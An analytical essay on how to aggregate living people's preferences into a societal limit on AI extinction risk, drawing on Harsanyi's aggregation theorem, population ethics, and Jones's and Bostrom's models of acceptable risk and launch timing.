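# Future generations and the aggregation of living people's preferences over AI extinction risk

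## From individual preferences to a limit on extinction risk

Advanced AI could make people much richer and cure many of the diseases that now kill them. But some AI researchers and philosophers think that a system more capable than humans, with different goals, might cause human extinction. Economists and philosophers have therefore asked how high the acceptable risk is, meaning the highest probability of extinction at which a person or society still prefers going ahead with AI to not doing so.

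Individuals will not agree on that number. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), an economic model of the trade-off, points out that poor people have more reason to gamble because extra consumption is worth more to them, while rich people and very risk-averse people have less reason. Reaching one answer requires preference aggregation, which means combining many individuals' preferences into one ranking for society. Any method of aggregation has to specify whose preferences to include. The obvious choice is living people, meaning everyone alive when society makes the decision. But extinction would also prevent the birth of everyone who would otherwise have come later, and those people have no preferences yet, so it is unclear who should count when a society decides how much AI extinction risk to accept.

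### Preferences over lotteries

In decision theory, a lottery is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. Going ahead with AI is a lottery between extinction and a much better life. Two people can both rank successful AI first, life without AI second and extinction last, yet differ enormously in the risk of extinction they would accept, so we can't infer how someone feels about the lottery from their ranking alone.

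Probabilities can measure how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) illustrates this with fruit. Suppose someone likes bananas most, then strawberries, then coconuts. If a banana has a utility of 1 and a coconut has a utility of 0, the utility of a strawberry is the chance of getting a banana, with a coconut otherwise, that this person would find exactly as good as a strawberry. If that chance is 50%, strawberries are halfway between the other two. If it is small, strawberries are only slightly better than coconuts for this person.

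On a scale where successful AI has a utility of 1 and extinction has a utility of 0, life without AI falls in between. A person who is indifferent between life without AI and a gamble with a 90% chance of successful AI and a 10% chance of extinction gives life without AI a utility of 0.9, and their acceptable risk is 10%. Acceptable risk is therefore a measure of utility, equal to 1 minus the utility of life without AI.

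Expected utility theory holds that a rational person prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The theory rests on four axioms. The first three are that a person can compare any two lotteries, that their preferences do not run in circles, and that mixing the same chance of a third lottery into both options does not reverse a preference. The fourth, continuity, matters most here. It implies that a small enough chance of any outcome, however bad, can be worth taking for a gain. Someone who would refuse every chance of extinction, however small and whatever the benefit, violates this axiom, and nothing below applies to them.

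The utility scale has no natural zero or unit, much like temperature in Celsius. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to them, leaves their preferences unchanged.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The economist John Harsanyi supplied the standard argument for adding people's utilities together, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives the theorem in a clean modern form. Take a finite group of individuals and all the lotteries over a finite set of outcomes, and assume that

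1. each individual's ranking of the lotteries obeys expected utility theory;
2. society's ranking of the lotteries obeys it too;
3. the Pareto principle holds: if everyone who counts is at least as well off under one option and someone is better off, society should prefer that option (and if everyone is equally well off under both, society should be indifferent).

The options in the third assumption are lotteries, so "better off" means having better prospects before anyone knows how things will turn out. From these assumptions it follows that society's utility for any option x is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

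W(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b

Here uᵢ is the utility of individual i, aᵢ is that individual's weight, and b is a constant that drops out of every comparison.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use an example to show why the Pareto principle and expected utility theory together require adding up individual utilities. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. Let the social utility of both getting coconuts be 0. Now compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives both of them their favourite and tails gives both a coconut. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Each person has a one-in-two chance of their favourite fruit either way, so by the Pareto principle society must be indifferent between the two tosses. By expected utility theory, the first is worth half the social utility of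 pleasing both, and the second is worth half the social utility of pleasing only Ann plus half that of pleasing only Bob. The social utility of pleasing both is therefore the sum of the social utilities of pleasing each alone. Applying the Pareto principle to cases where only one of them has anything at stake then shows that each term in the sum depends on that person's own utility.

An egalitarian may well object at the first step, because the first coin always leaves Ann and Bob equal and the second never does. Greaves lists this among the reasons philosophers have given for rejecting the Pareto principle when it applies to prospects. Another, which she attributes to Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, is that we should defer to people's tastes but not to their factual beliefs. That objection would be serious for AI, where people disagree about how likely extinction is. The version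 of the theorem above avoids it by having everyone evaluate the same lotteries with the same probabilities. It adds up each person's willingness to run a risk of a stated size and leaves open how large the risk really is.

The result still holds approximately if the Pareto principle fails slightly. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, lets society rank a unanimously favoured option below the alternative, as long as the gap in social utility never exceeds some amount ε. Society's utility is then within ε/2 of an exact weighted sum of individual utilities.

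The theorem leaves two things open. The first is the size of the weights. d'Aspremont and Mongin note in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* that Harsanyi's original condition, which only requires society to be indifferent whenever everyone is, allows some weights to be zero or even negative. The stronger Pareto principle above makes them all positive. Equal weights require a further condition, anonymity, under which it makes no difference who occupies which position. They also mean little unless different people's utilities are measured in the same units, as Harsanyi (2008) insisted in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*.

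The other is the list of individuals, and it matters more for what follows. d’Aspremont and Mongin begin from a given set of people numbered 1 to n. Greaves describes the population as "assumed fixed" and sets aside questions about its size. The theorem's weighted sum covers whoever is on the list, whether that is the adults of one country or all living people. None of the three assumptions favours one list over another.

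The theorem in its original form also does not compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, though later writers have built versions that do. Harsanyi observed that maximising the sum of utilities and maximising their average are equivalent in practice when the number of people is constant, and he set population policy aside as the exception. When the number varies, the two can favour different outcomes. Two people with a utility of 10 each have a total of 20 and an average of 10, whereas four people with 6 each have a total of 24 and an average of 6. The total favours the larger group and the average favours the smaller, and a theorem about a fixed group does not determine which to use. This limitation matters here because extinction would change the number of future people about as much as anything could.

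### The risk limit

Take one person. Let s be their utility if society does not go ahead with AI, g their utility if it goes ahead and all goes well, and 0 their utility if humanity dies out, with g greater than s and both above zero. If the probability of extinction is p, going ahead has an expected utility of

(1 − p) × g + p × 0 = (1 − p)g.

The person prefers this to s as long as p is below **1 − s/g**, which is their acceptable risk. If success would double their utility, they accept up to a 50% chance of extinction. If success would increase it by only 10%, the limit is about 9%.

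For society, replace s and g with the weighted sums from Harsanyi's theorem:

**acceptable risk = 1 − (weighted sum of s) / (weighted sum of g)**

Suppose a society has two members, both with s = 1. The first has g = 2 and so would accept a 50% risk. The second has g = 1.25 and would accept a 20% risk. With equal weights, the s values sum to 2 and the g values to 3.25, so society's limit is 1 − 2/3.25, or 38.5%.

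Below a risk of 20% both members want to go ahead, and above 50% neither does, so the Pareto principle alone determines the social choice. Between those limits they disagree, and the choice depends on the weighted sum of their utilities. At a risk of 30%, for example, the first person's expected utility rises from 1 to 1.4 and the second's falls from 1 to 0.875. The total rises, so society proceeds against the second person's wishes. The social limit is also higher than the simple average of the two individual limits, which is 35%, because the person with more to gain has a larger effect on the sum.

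That pull depends on the units used for each person's utilities. If the second person's utilities are rewritten as s = 10 and g = 12.5, their preferences and their own limit of 20% stay the same, but the equal-weight limit for society falls from 38.5% to 24.1%. Society's limit therefore requires comparing utilities between people, although each individual limit does not. It also depends on who is counted. With the original numbers, adding a third living person with s = 1 and g = 1.05, who alone would accept a risk of up to 4.8%, lowers society's limit from 38.5% to 30.2%.

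In practice, the decision might not depend on the sum. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), expect that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies whose aversion to existential risk seems exceptionally low will probably make it. If the first member of the two-person society decides alone, the limit is 50%. Growiec and Prettner also consider it largely unexplored how differing attitudes to risk combine across humanity, and their own model, like most, has a single planner with a single attitude to risk.

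The fraction 1 − s/g appears throughout the literature, but papers define s and g differently. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses the remaining life expectancy of people alive today, adjusted for quality of life. If m₀ is the yearly death rate without AI, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life in each case, then s is q₀/m₀, g is q₁/m₁, and the limit is 1 − q₀m₁/(q₁m₀). Jones uses the same ratio, but his s and g add up the discounted utility of everyone alive at each future date. Because his population has a birth rate, his sum includes people born later, whereas Bostrom's calculation covers only people alive today.

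The model gives extinction the same value as one's own death and measures s and g only by the length and quality of one's own life, so it treats each person as caring only about their own life. Setting the value of extinction at 0 is harmless, since the scale has no natural zero. Jones acknowledges that in his model a 10% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because both give each individual a 10% chance of dying. He adds that many people feel the first is worse, and giving weight to that feeling could lower the limit. Someone who minds extinction more than their own death, for instance out of concern for their descendants, would accept less risk than the formula allows.

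### Living, future and possible people

Future people are those who will be born after the decision. Possible people are those who will exist under some choices or outcomes but not others. For many ordinary policies the two groups differ, at least roughly. A city choosing where to put a new reservoir can assume that much the same children will be born next month wherever it goes, so it can treat those children as future people but not possible people. But if extinction would come soon after the decision, nearly all future people are also possible people, because a child conceived next year, or anyone in a later generation, will exist only if humanity survives until then. Living people may die early in one outcome and live for centuries in another, but they exist in both, so each outcome can be better or worse for them.

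Bostrom likewise limits his calculation to the interests of existing people. He distinguishes this from an impersonal perspective, which includes all the generations that might come to exist. The main dispute is whether a society may also leave out possible people when it sets its limit on extinction risk, on the grounds that they may never exist. The other is how far the limit would move if possible people were counted, or if the utilities of living people included what they want for later generations.

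## Why people not yet born drop out of the sum

A short argument leads from preference aggregation to the omission of people not yet born:

1. Society's ranking of its options depends only on the preferences of those who count.
2. Those who count are the people alive now.
3. People who are never born have no preferences.

It seems to follow that if extinction prevents someone's birth, that person's non-existence does not lower the sum, because the sum has no term for them. Living people may mind the absence of later generations, in which case extinction would lower their own utilities.

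Some future people are left out of the sum because of premise 2 alone. Broome (1994), in *Discounting the Future*, gives the example of nuclear waste, which stays dangerous for many thousands of years. Suppose a leak in the year 2300 would injure people who will be born whatever we decide about storage. They will have preferences, and they would surely prefer sound containers, so a society that dropped premise 2 would have to count them.

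Dropping premise 2 does much less to include the people whose births extinction would prevent. Even if society counts everyone who ever lives, that group doesn't include them if humanity dies out, so they have no preferences in that outcome to weigh against anyone else's. Excluding them requires premise 3.

### How secure the premises are

Premise 1 is the usual starting point in economics. Robinson (1990), in *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, reports that mainstream economists base their normative arguments on individuals' existing preferences and rarely question this, whereas many philosophers doubt that an attitude's popularity shows it is morally acceptable. Economists have not always thought this way. Bentham and Hume both noticed that people care less about distant events and concluded that governments should counteract the tendency.

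Someone who rejects premise 1 could rank outcomes by well-being instead of preferences. Broome pictures this as a grid, with time along one axis and possible people along the other, and each person's well-being filled in for the years they are alive. An action's value depends on the whole grid. But this alone doesn't bring possible people back into the sum, because we would still need to decide whether it is a loss when someone never lives and their row stays empty.

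Premise 2 has divided economists for about a century. Stephen Marglin, whom Broome quotes, took it as an axiom that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present members. Arthur Pigou thought the state was a trustee for unborn generations too. Broome does not judge between them, because he is asking which action would have the best results. A government might have a duty to do what its electorate wants even when something else would be better, so premise 2 could be right about what a democratic government should do and wrong about which outcome is best. Whether premise 2 has a good moral defence is also disputed.

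Harsanyi's theorem does not determine whose preferences to include in the sum, because it works for any list of individuals. The economists Tangren Feng and Shaowei Ke note in their *Supplement to “Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto”* (2018) that the list can mix generations, so the same mathematics yields a sum for the living and their grandchildren, or for the grandchildren only.

Market prices now reflect only the values of people alive today. Broome also imagines a trust that would represent future generations in the market by borrowing against their earnings and buying resources for their use, which would transfer a great deal of wealth from us to them. The trustees would know what to do about nuclear waste, but to decide how much to spend on preventing extinction, they would first need to know whether being born benefits the people they represent.

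Premise 3 looks obviously true, but it is easy to defend with a bad reason. Golosov, Jones and Tertilt (2006), in *Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth*, point out that economists can infer living people's preferences from their choices but cannot observe the preferences of the unborn. They add in a footnote that the same is true of people who will certainly be born later, whose preferences economists routinely assume. So the inability to observe preferences can't justify counting people who will be born while leaving out those who only might be. A better reason is that a future person will eventually have preferences and someone who is never born will not.

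Even granting premise 3, the conclusion needs a further assumption. Having no utility is different from having a utility of zero. If people who are never born have no utility at all, the sums for survival and extinction cover different groups, and we can't compare them using a theorem about a fixed group. The argument counts the absence of these people's utilities as no loss, and the economics of population size shows how much depends on that assumption.

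### Comparing outcomes in which different people exist

Golosov and colleagues asked whether families could have inefficiently few or many children. They began by comparing two allocations. In one, two people are born and each consumes one unit of a good. In the other, only one person is born and consumes two units. The ordinary Pareto principle compares allocations person by person, so it can't be applied to someone who exists in only one of them.

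To make any comparison, they need to know who is the same person in both allocations. They identify people by their place in a family tree, so that someone might be the second child of the third child of person 1. The first generation is alive in every allocation, and everyone else may or may not be born. They then propose two versions of efficiency:

- An allocation is **A-efficient** if no other feasible allocation leaves everyone who is born in both at least as well off and makes at least one of them better off.
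- An allocation is **P-efficient** if it passes the same test for every potential person, where each potential person also has a utility for the allocations in which they are not born.

When one allocation beats another by either test, it A-dominates or P-dominates it.

In the simple case, suppose that both people care only about their own consumption and that only the elder is born in both allocations. The elder consumes two units instead of one if the younger is never born. A-efficiency compares only the elder's utility, so the one-person allocation A-dominates. Under P-efficiency, the result also depends on the younger person's utility when unborn. If a life with one unit is better than being unborn, the one-person allocation makes the younger person worse off and the elder better off, so neither allocation dominates. If a life with one unit is worse, the one-person allocation also P-dominates.

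A-efficiency differs from letting the living decide because it gives weight to a child who is not yet born when the parent decides, as long as the child is born in both allocations. Golosov and colleagues describe a parent with 100 units to share out, where raising a child costs 24 and the enjoyment of c units is √c. The parent's utility is the sum of the whole family's enjoyment. The parent would most like to have two children and share equally, which gives everyone about 17 units and the parent a utility of about 12.5. With one child and 38 units each, the parent's utility is 12.3. Yet the one-child allocation is also A-efficient. The first child is born either way, and adding a second without harming the first would leave the parent and the second child with 7 units each, cutting the parent's utility to about 11.5. A-efficiency therefore drops premise 2 of the argument above and keeps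 premise 3.

If extinction would come soon, however, the only people born in both outcomes are those already alive. Suppose they can choose between two futures. In the first, they enjoy very rich lives, have no children and are the last generation. In the second, they lead ordinary lives and humanity continues for a thousand generations. If they are selfish, the first future A-dominates the second. Under P-efficiency, if all these lives are better than not being born, neither future dominates, because the second is worse for the living but better for everyone born later.

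*Property rights and efficiency in OLG models with endogenous fertility* (Schoonbroodt and Tertilt, 2013) opens with a similar case. People value only their own consumption, children are expensive, and parents have no claim on their children's wages. Nobody has children, so when the first generation grows old there are no workers, nothing is produced, and the old are miserable. Giving parents a share of their children's wages solves the problem, and Schoonbroodt and Tertilt remark that one could argue the children are no worse off, since otherwise they would not be alive. The childless outcome is A-inefficient, but only because the parents go hungry. This depends on production needing human labour. If machines could do all the work, selfish parents would lose nothing by being the last generation, and the childless outcome would be A-efficient.

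Both definitions apply to outcomes that are known for sure, but developing AI is a gamble. The natural extension of A-efficiency compares prospects only for people who exist however the gamble turns out, which again means the living. If each of them has a utility of 1 without AI and 2 with successful AI, they all have better prospects with AI at any extinction risk below 50%, so developing it A-dominates not developing it.

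For P-efficiency, let s be a possible person's utility if society holds back, g their utility if AI succeeds, and u₀ their utility if they are never born. They gain from going ahead as long as the probability of extinction is below

(g − s) / (g − u₀)

Possible people could have the same s and g as the living, and with u₀ at 0 their limit would also be 50%. But those born in later centuries might enjoy most of the benefits anyway, because a society that holds back now could still develop safer AI before their time. Suppose that for them s is 1.9 and g is 2. Their limit is then 5% if u₀ is 0, 10% if u₀ is 1, and 50% if u₀ is 1.8. At a 30% risk, the living gain from going ahead, but whether possible people also gain depends on u₀, which nobody can observe. If they gain, going ahead P-dominates, and if they lose, neither option dominates, so P-efficiency leaves the two unranked and sets no limit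 on the risk.

Each notion has another awkward consequence. Golosov and colleagues note that if being born is always better than not, a population can never be too large under P-efficiency, because any reduction harms whoever is no longer born. A-dominance can rank allocations in a cycle. For example, a parent could be equally well off in three allocations, each with two of three possible children. In the first, child 1 has two units and child 2 has one. In the second, child 2 has two and child 3 has one. In the third, child 3 has two and child 1 has one. Moving from the first to the second, from the second to the third, or from the third back to the first makes the only child born in both allocations better off. Harsanyi's theorem requires a social ranking without cycles, so A-dominance can't supply that ranking when the population varies.

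Pérez-Nievas (2023), in *Efficiency with endogenous population growth. Do children have too many rights?*, argues that any extension of the Pareto principle to changing populations involves a value judgement. Under A-dominance, adding a person who makes no difference to anyone else leaves social welfare unchanged, however good or terrible that person's life is. He therefore reinterprets u₀ as the lowest utility at which adding a new person doesn't make society worse off. This reading requires no preferences from the unborn, so it is compatible with premise 3. But it is incompatible with premise 1, because society's ranking now includes a judgement about added lives that need not be anyone's preference.

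### Counting later generations whose existence is fixed

Economists have mostly treated the problem of future generations as a question of discounting, or giving benefits less weight the later they arrive. Robinson notes that US federal agencies had to use a discount rate of 10% a year in their cost-benefit analyses. At that rate, a benefit a century away is worth less than a ten-thousandth of the same benefit today.

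Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, ask what discount rate a planner should use if later generations count. In their model, each generation lives for one period and cares somewhat about the consumption of the generations after it. Under *current-generation Pareto*, the planner must prefer one policy to another whenever everyone now alive does. If the present generation would unanimously wreck the environment to consume more, the planner has to let them. *Intergenerational Pareto* binds the planner only when every individual in the present and all later generations shares the preference, so the planner may protect the environment even if the present generation objects.

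Even a planner who gives later generations no weight satisfies this condition, because the present generation shares any preference that everyone in every generation holds. Feng and Ke therefore also require that the planner never ignore anyone from any generation. By Harsanyi's theorem, the planner's utility is then a weighted sum of the utilities of all present and future individuals, with every weight above zero.

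A small example shows why this makes the planner more patient. Suppose each generation is one person, who values the next generation's consumption half as much as their own and the following generation's a quarter as much. A planner who follows only generation 1 puts weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 on the consumption of the three generations. But generation 2 values its own consumption fully, so if the planner also gives generation 2's utility a weight of 0.4, the weight on its consumption rises to 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. Generation 3's consumption gets 0.25 from generation 1 and 0.2 from generation 2, and a weight of 0.36 on generation 3's own utility brings the total to 0.81. With weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.81, the planner discounts by only 10% per generation, although every individual discounts by 50%. Feng and Ke show that when people also have different tastes and the horizon is long enough, the planner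 generally has to be more patient than the most patient individual is over the long run.

None of this assigns a value to extinction. The model has the same number of people in every generation, and each of them has a utility for every policy, so every generation always exists. In the example, the planner multiplies generation 2's utility by 0.4, but if generation 2 never exists, it has no utility to multiply. We could treat extinction as the worst possible level of consumption, which has a utility of 0 in the model, but that would assign a utility to people who are never born, as P-efficiency does.

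Some models make this assignment without drawing attention to it. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) suppose that each year everyone faces a probability m of dying individually and a probability M of human extinction. A selfish person values consumption t years from now in proportion to (1 − m)ᵗ(1 − M)ᵗ, the chance of being alive then. Both risks enter the formula in the same way, so extinction counts for no more than one's own death, as in Jones's model.

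For a family line of constant size that cares about all its members equally, births make up for individual deaths and only the factor (1 − M)ᵗ remains. Years after extinction add nothing to the total, so Growiec and Prettner in effect set the utility of the unborn at zero. With a constant utility of 1 a year, the whole future is worth 1/M. Extinction is now a loss, but the same cut in risk is worth less when the risk is higher. Cutting the yearly risk from 1% to 0.9% raises the total from 100 to about 111, while cutting it from 2% to 1.9% raises it only from 50 to about 52.6. A family that learns extinction is more likely therefore has less reason to spend on avoiding it, which is the paradox in the paper's title.

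### The living are not a fixed group

Premise 2 refers to the people alive "now", a group that changes constantly. Bostrom puts the world's median age at a little over 30, so nearly half of the people alive today had not been born thirty years ago. At the present rate of 170,000 deaths a day, which he also cites, about 1.9 billion people will die over the next thirty years, and people born in that time will make up a large share of those alive at the end.

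This can make a limit on extinction risk go out of date. Suppose a government today plans to launch an advanced AI system in thirty years and measures utility by remaining years of life. Members of today's population who are still alive at the launch will have an average of 20 years left without AI and 80 if it succeeds, so their limit is 1 − 20/80, or 75%. Those who have died by then have nothing at stake. Suppose also that as many people have been born since the plan was made as there are survivors, and that these newcomers have 60 years left without AI and 80 with it. Including them lowers the limit to 1 − 80/160, or 50%. A launch with a 60% risk would then be acceptable under the limit set today but unacceptable under the limit for everyone alive at the launch. The newcomers are born before the launch, so the launch can't prevent them from existing, and only premise 2 excluded them.

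If the government recalculates the limit each year for whoever is alive, its plans may not hold. Feng and Ke prove that if a planner follows the preferences of the living in every period and also discounts at a constant rate, which keeps plans consistent over time, the planner must in general copy one individual's preferences. Even two people are enough to cause the problem. Suppose one values each period at 0.9 times the period before and the other at 0.5 times. With equal weights, the planner values the next period at 0.7 and the one after at the average of 0.81 and 0.25, which is 0.53. Offered a benefit of 1 next period or 1.4 the period after, the planner chooses to wait, since 1.4 × 0.53 is 0.74, which is more than 0.7. When the next period arrives, the choice is between 1 immediately and 1.4 × 0.7 = 0.98 later, so the planner takes the smaller benefit. The plan changes even if the new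 generation has exactly the same preferences as its parents. A society could therefore resolve to wait for a safer AI system and then, when the time came, launch the riskier one.

### Climate damage and extinction

Climate policy also burdens people not yet born, but it doesn't raise the same problem, because there will still be people later whose preferences count. Broome's example of the grid compares controlling greenhouse gases with carrying on as usual. Controlling them makes people worse off in the near future, and in his illustration it leaves more people alive later, with better and longer lives. Carrying on as usual still leaves people in the later rows of the grid. They have preferences about the climate they live in, and any later society that aggregates its living members' preferences will include theirs. They can blame us and change the policy, and we could set money aside now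 to compensate them.

The contrast is less sharp than this suggests, because climate policy affects who is born. Over a few generations it changes which people meet and when they have children, so many of those who suffer from a hotter climate would not have existed under a different policy. If being the same person requires having the same parents and the same moment of conception, most distant-future victims of climate change are possible people too, and A-efficiency ignores their losses. Golosov and colleagues avoid this by identifying people by their place in the family tree. If someone's third child has a second child under both policies, that grandchild counts as the same person in both cases and is worse off in the hotter world.

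Identifying future people by their places in the family tree does not help, because after extinction those places are empty. Extinction also leaves no later generation to reject the limit on risk that a society chose. If a society accepts a 30% risk of extinction from AI and survives, later generations can judge whether the risk was too high, but all of them will be people for whom the gamble turned out well.

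## How much extinction risk living people would accept for themselves

If society counts only living people, and only the length and quality of their own lives, the acceptable extinction risk depends mainly on how AI would benefit them. The limit is usually a few percent if AI would only make them wealthier, but it can exceed 90% if AI would make their lives many times longer. Both figures come from the formula 1 − s/g, with different assumptions about how much successful AI would be worth.

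### Getting richer

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when society should keep using AI and when it should stop. In the simpler of his two models, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, but each year of use carries a 1% chance of human extinction. Society decides how long to run the AI and then keeps the higher consumption permanently. Jones chose the 1% figure for illustration.

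Jones weighs the gain against the risk using the value of a year of life, which in the United States is around $250,000, or about six times average yearly consumption. A 1% chance of losing every future year is therefore as bad as a 6% cut in consumption. The AI raises consumption by 10%, so the first year is worth the risk. But as people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption. Once it is worth ten times their yearly consumption, the risk from another year of AI cancels out the gain, and they should stop using it.

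How soon they reach that point depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls, which economists describe with a parameter, γ. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility however rich people already are. They should then run the AI for 40 years, until they consume 55 times as much as today, and accept a 33% chance of extinction. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much utility as the one before. They should then stop after four and a half years, when they consume 57% more than today, and accept a 4% chance of extinction. When γ is 3, they should accept a 2% chance.

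The 33% figure is sensitive to the AI's yearly extinction risk. If that risk is 2%, the expected loss in the first year is equivalent to 12% of consumption, while the gain is only 10%, so even people with logarithmic utility should never switch the AI on.

In Jones's second model, a single gamble at the start determines whether AI kills everyone immediately or raises consumption growth from 2% to 10% a year. In a more extreme version, success immediately makes consumption infinite. When γ is 2, even infinite consumption adds surprisingly little utility. If we set average American consumption at 1, the yearly utility of consuming c is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and approaches 7 as c grows. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level, infinite consumption would justify a risk of up to 1 − 6/7, or 14%. But with the discounting Jones assumes, ordinary growth would bring people half of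 that gain anyway, which lowers the maximum risk to 7%.

The table gives the highest one-time risk worth taking in Jones's second model. In the last two columns, AI also halves the yearly death rate.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
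| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

At a γ of 1 or less, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics assumes a γ above 1. The maximum risk a person would accept also varies with wealth. With γ at 2 and growth of 10%, someone who consumes half as much as the average American would accept a risk of 10%, while someone who consumes twice as much as the average would accept only 2.4%.

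Jones's sum includes people born later, but including them doesn't change these numbers. The discount rate and the birth rate enter his formulas only as the difference between them, which he sets at 1%. The limits would be the same if he counted only living people and they discounted their own futures by 1% a year.

### Living longer

Halving the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With γ at 2 and growth of 10%, this raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%. Most of the 29% comes from the extra years of life. If AI halved the death rate without raising growth, the acceptable risk would still be about 26%.

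Longer lives matter so much because they are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units" as extinction risk, which takes away years of life. Each extra year adds a whole year of life, whereas extra consumption can only improve a year up to a ceiling. Without discounting, and if every year is equally good, a person would accept up to a 50% risk of immediate death to live 200 years instead of 100. Discounting reduces this because the extra years come late. At 1% a year, a life expectancy of 100 years is worth 50 years today and one of 200 years is worth 67, so the maximum acceptable risk falls to 25% (1 − 50/67).

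Patience therefore lowers the extinction risk living people would accept for faster growth, but raises the risk they would accept for longer lives. If they didn't discount the future at all, the most risk they would accept with γ at 2 would fall from 4.9% to 3.5% when AI only speeds up growth, since ordinary growth would eventually make them rich anyway. When AI also halves the death rate, it would rise from 29% to 52%.

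### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to develop AI to a patient with advanced heart disease deciding whether to have a risky operation. Without the operation, the patient has perhaps several months to live, with a small but growing chance of dying each day. The operation might kill them at once, but if it works they gain many healthy years. Critics of AI development often compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks this is the wrong comparison, because a person who declines to play is safe, whereas everyone alive today will die without some medical breakthrough.

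Bostrom's first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average living person has about 40 years left (world life expectancy at birth, 73, minus the median age, rounded down). Bostrom supposes that if superintelligence succeeds, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Launching then increases expected years of life as long as the extinction risk is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

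The limit rises to 98.6% if life after the launch is also twice as good. It doesn't depend much on the exact figure of 1,400 years, since a life expectancy of 400 years would still give 90%. But the limit is this high only if successful AI makes life very long. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The model's 97% limit also depends on valuing a year in the distant future as much as a year now. Discounting future years at 3% a year cuts the limit to 44%. Bostrom also considers that people may value extra years less when they already expect many. For example, few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them. Combining 3% discounting with the rate of diminishing value he takes from health economics lowers the limit to 35%. Both figures are much closer to Jones's for longer lives.

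### When living people would launch

A patient may do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon, and researchers may be able to make AI safer before anyone launches it. Bostrom's next model supposes that the risk of extinction at launch falls by a fixed proportion each year. Let P be the current risk, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, m₀ the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch. To live as long as possible on average, people should keep waiting while

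r × P > m₀ × (1 − P) − m₁

The left side is the reduction in extinction risk from waiting a little longer. The right side contains the chance of dying in the meantime, which deprives someone of the long life only if the launch would have succeeded. The small term m₁ accounts for the time they spend alive while waiting.

If the extinction risk from launching superintelligence starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, living people would live longest on average if the launch came after 8.8 years, when the risk is 32%. They would get an average of 774 years, compared with 700 if the launch were immediate. So although they would prefer a 97% risk to never having superintelligence, they would not choose a risk anywhere near that high if waiting could reduce it. Waiting until the risk fell to 1% would take 76 years. By then 85% of them would have died, and their average, including those who died before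 the launch, would be only 240 years. For people who would be born centuries from now, waiting 76 years instead of 8.8 would cut the chance that extinction prevents their births from 32% to 1%.

The formulas in Bostrom's appendices give the following best waits when the initial risk is 50%.

| Yearly fall in risk | Discount rate | Life after launch | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
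| 1% | none | equally good | none | 50% |
| 5% | none | equally good | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 50% | none | equally good | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 5% | 3% | equally good | 15.3 years | 23% |
| 5% | none | twice as good | 8.5 years | 32% |
| 5% | 3% | twice as good | 5.7 years | 37% |

Both slow and fast safety progress favour an early launch, because waiting achieves little if progress is slow and the safety work is soon finished if it is fast. The effect of discounting depends on how good life is after the launch. If life is no better than now, only longer, discounting reduces the value of the distant centuries, so people wait longer to protect the years just ahead. If life is twice as good, impatient people want to reach it sooner, so discounting shortens the wait.

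These waits are probably too short. The model uses a death rate of 2.5% a year for living people, which gives the right average remaining lifespan of 40 years but puts too many deaths early. Only about 0.75% of the world's population now dies each year. That rate will rise as today's population ages, but for the first decade or so, far fewer people would die during the wait than in the model.

Bostrom then drops the assumption of steady safety progress. He expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished system and can test it before releasing it widely, and to learn more slowly after that. In many of these cases the best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach that stage quickly and then pause for a few months or years. The pause can be shorter if the system keeps passing tests and longer if it keeps failing them.

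Bostrom's paper leaves out possible people and what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds and whether we live in a simulation. He also points out that nobody controls the timing of AI alone, that a badly run pause could push development into secret military projects, and that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. When he posted the paper online, he added that finding the best timing all things considered would require weighing other important factors, and he advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

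### Old and young

People vary widely around the average of 40 years left to live. Age makes little difference if the only choice is between launching now and never launching. Someone with 8 years left would accept an extinction risk of up to 99.4%, and someone with 60 years left would accept up to 95.7%. Age matters much more if people can choose to wait. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the first person would launch immediately, while the second would wait about 15 years, until the risk was 23%.

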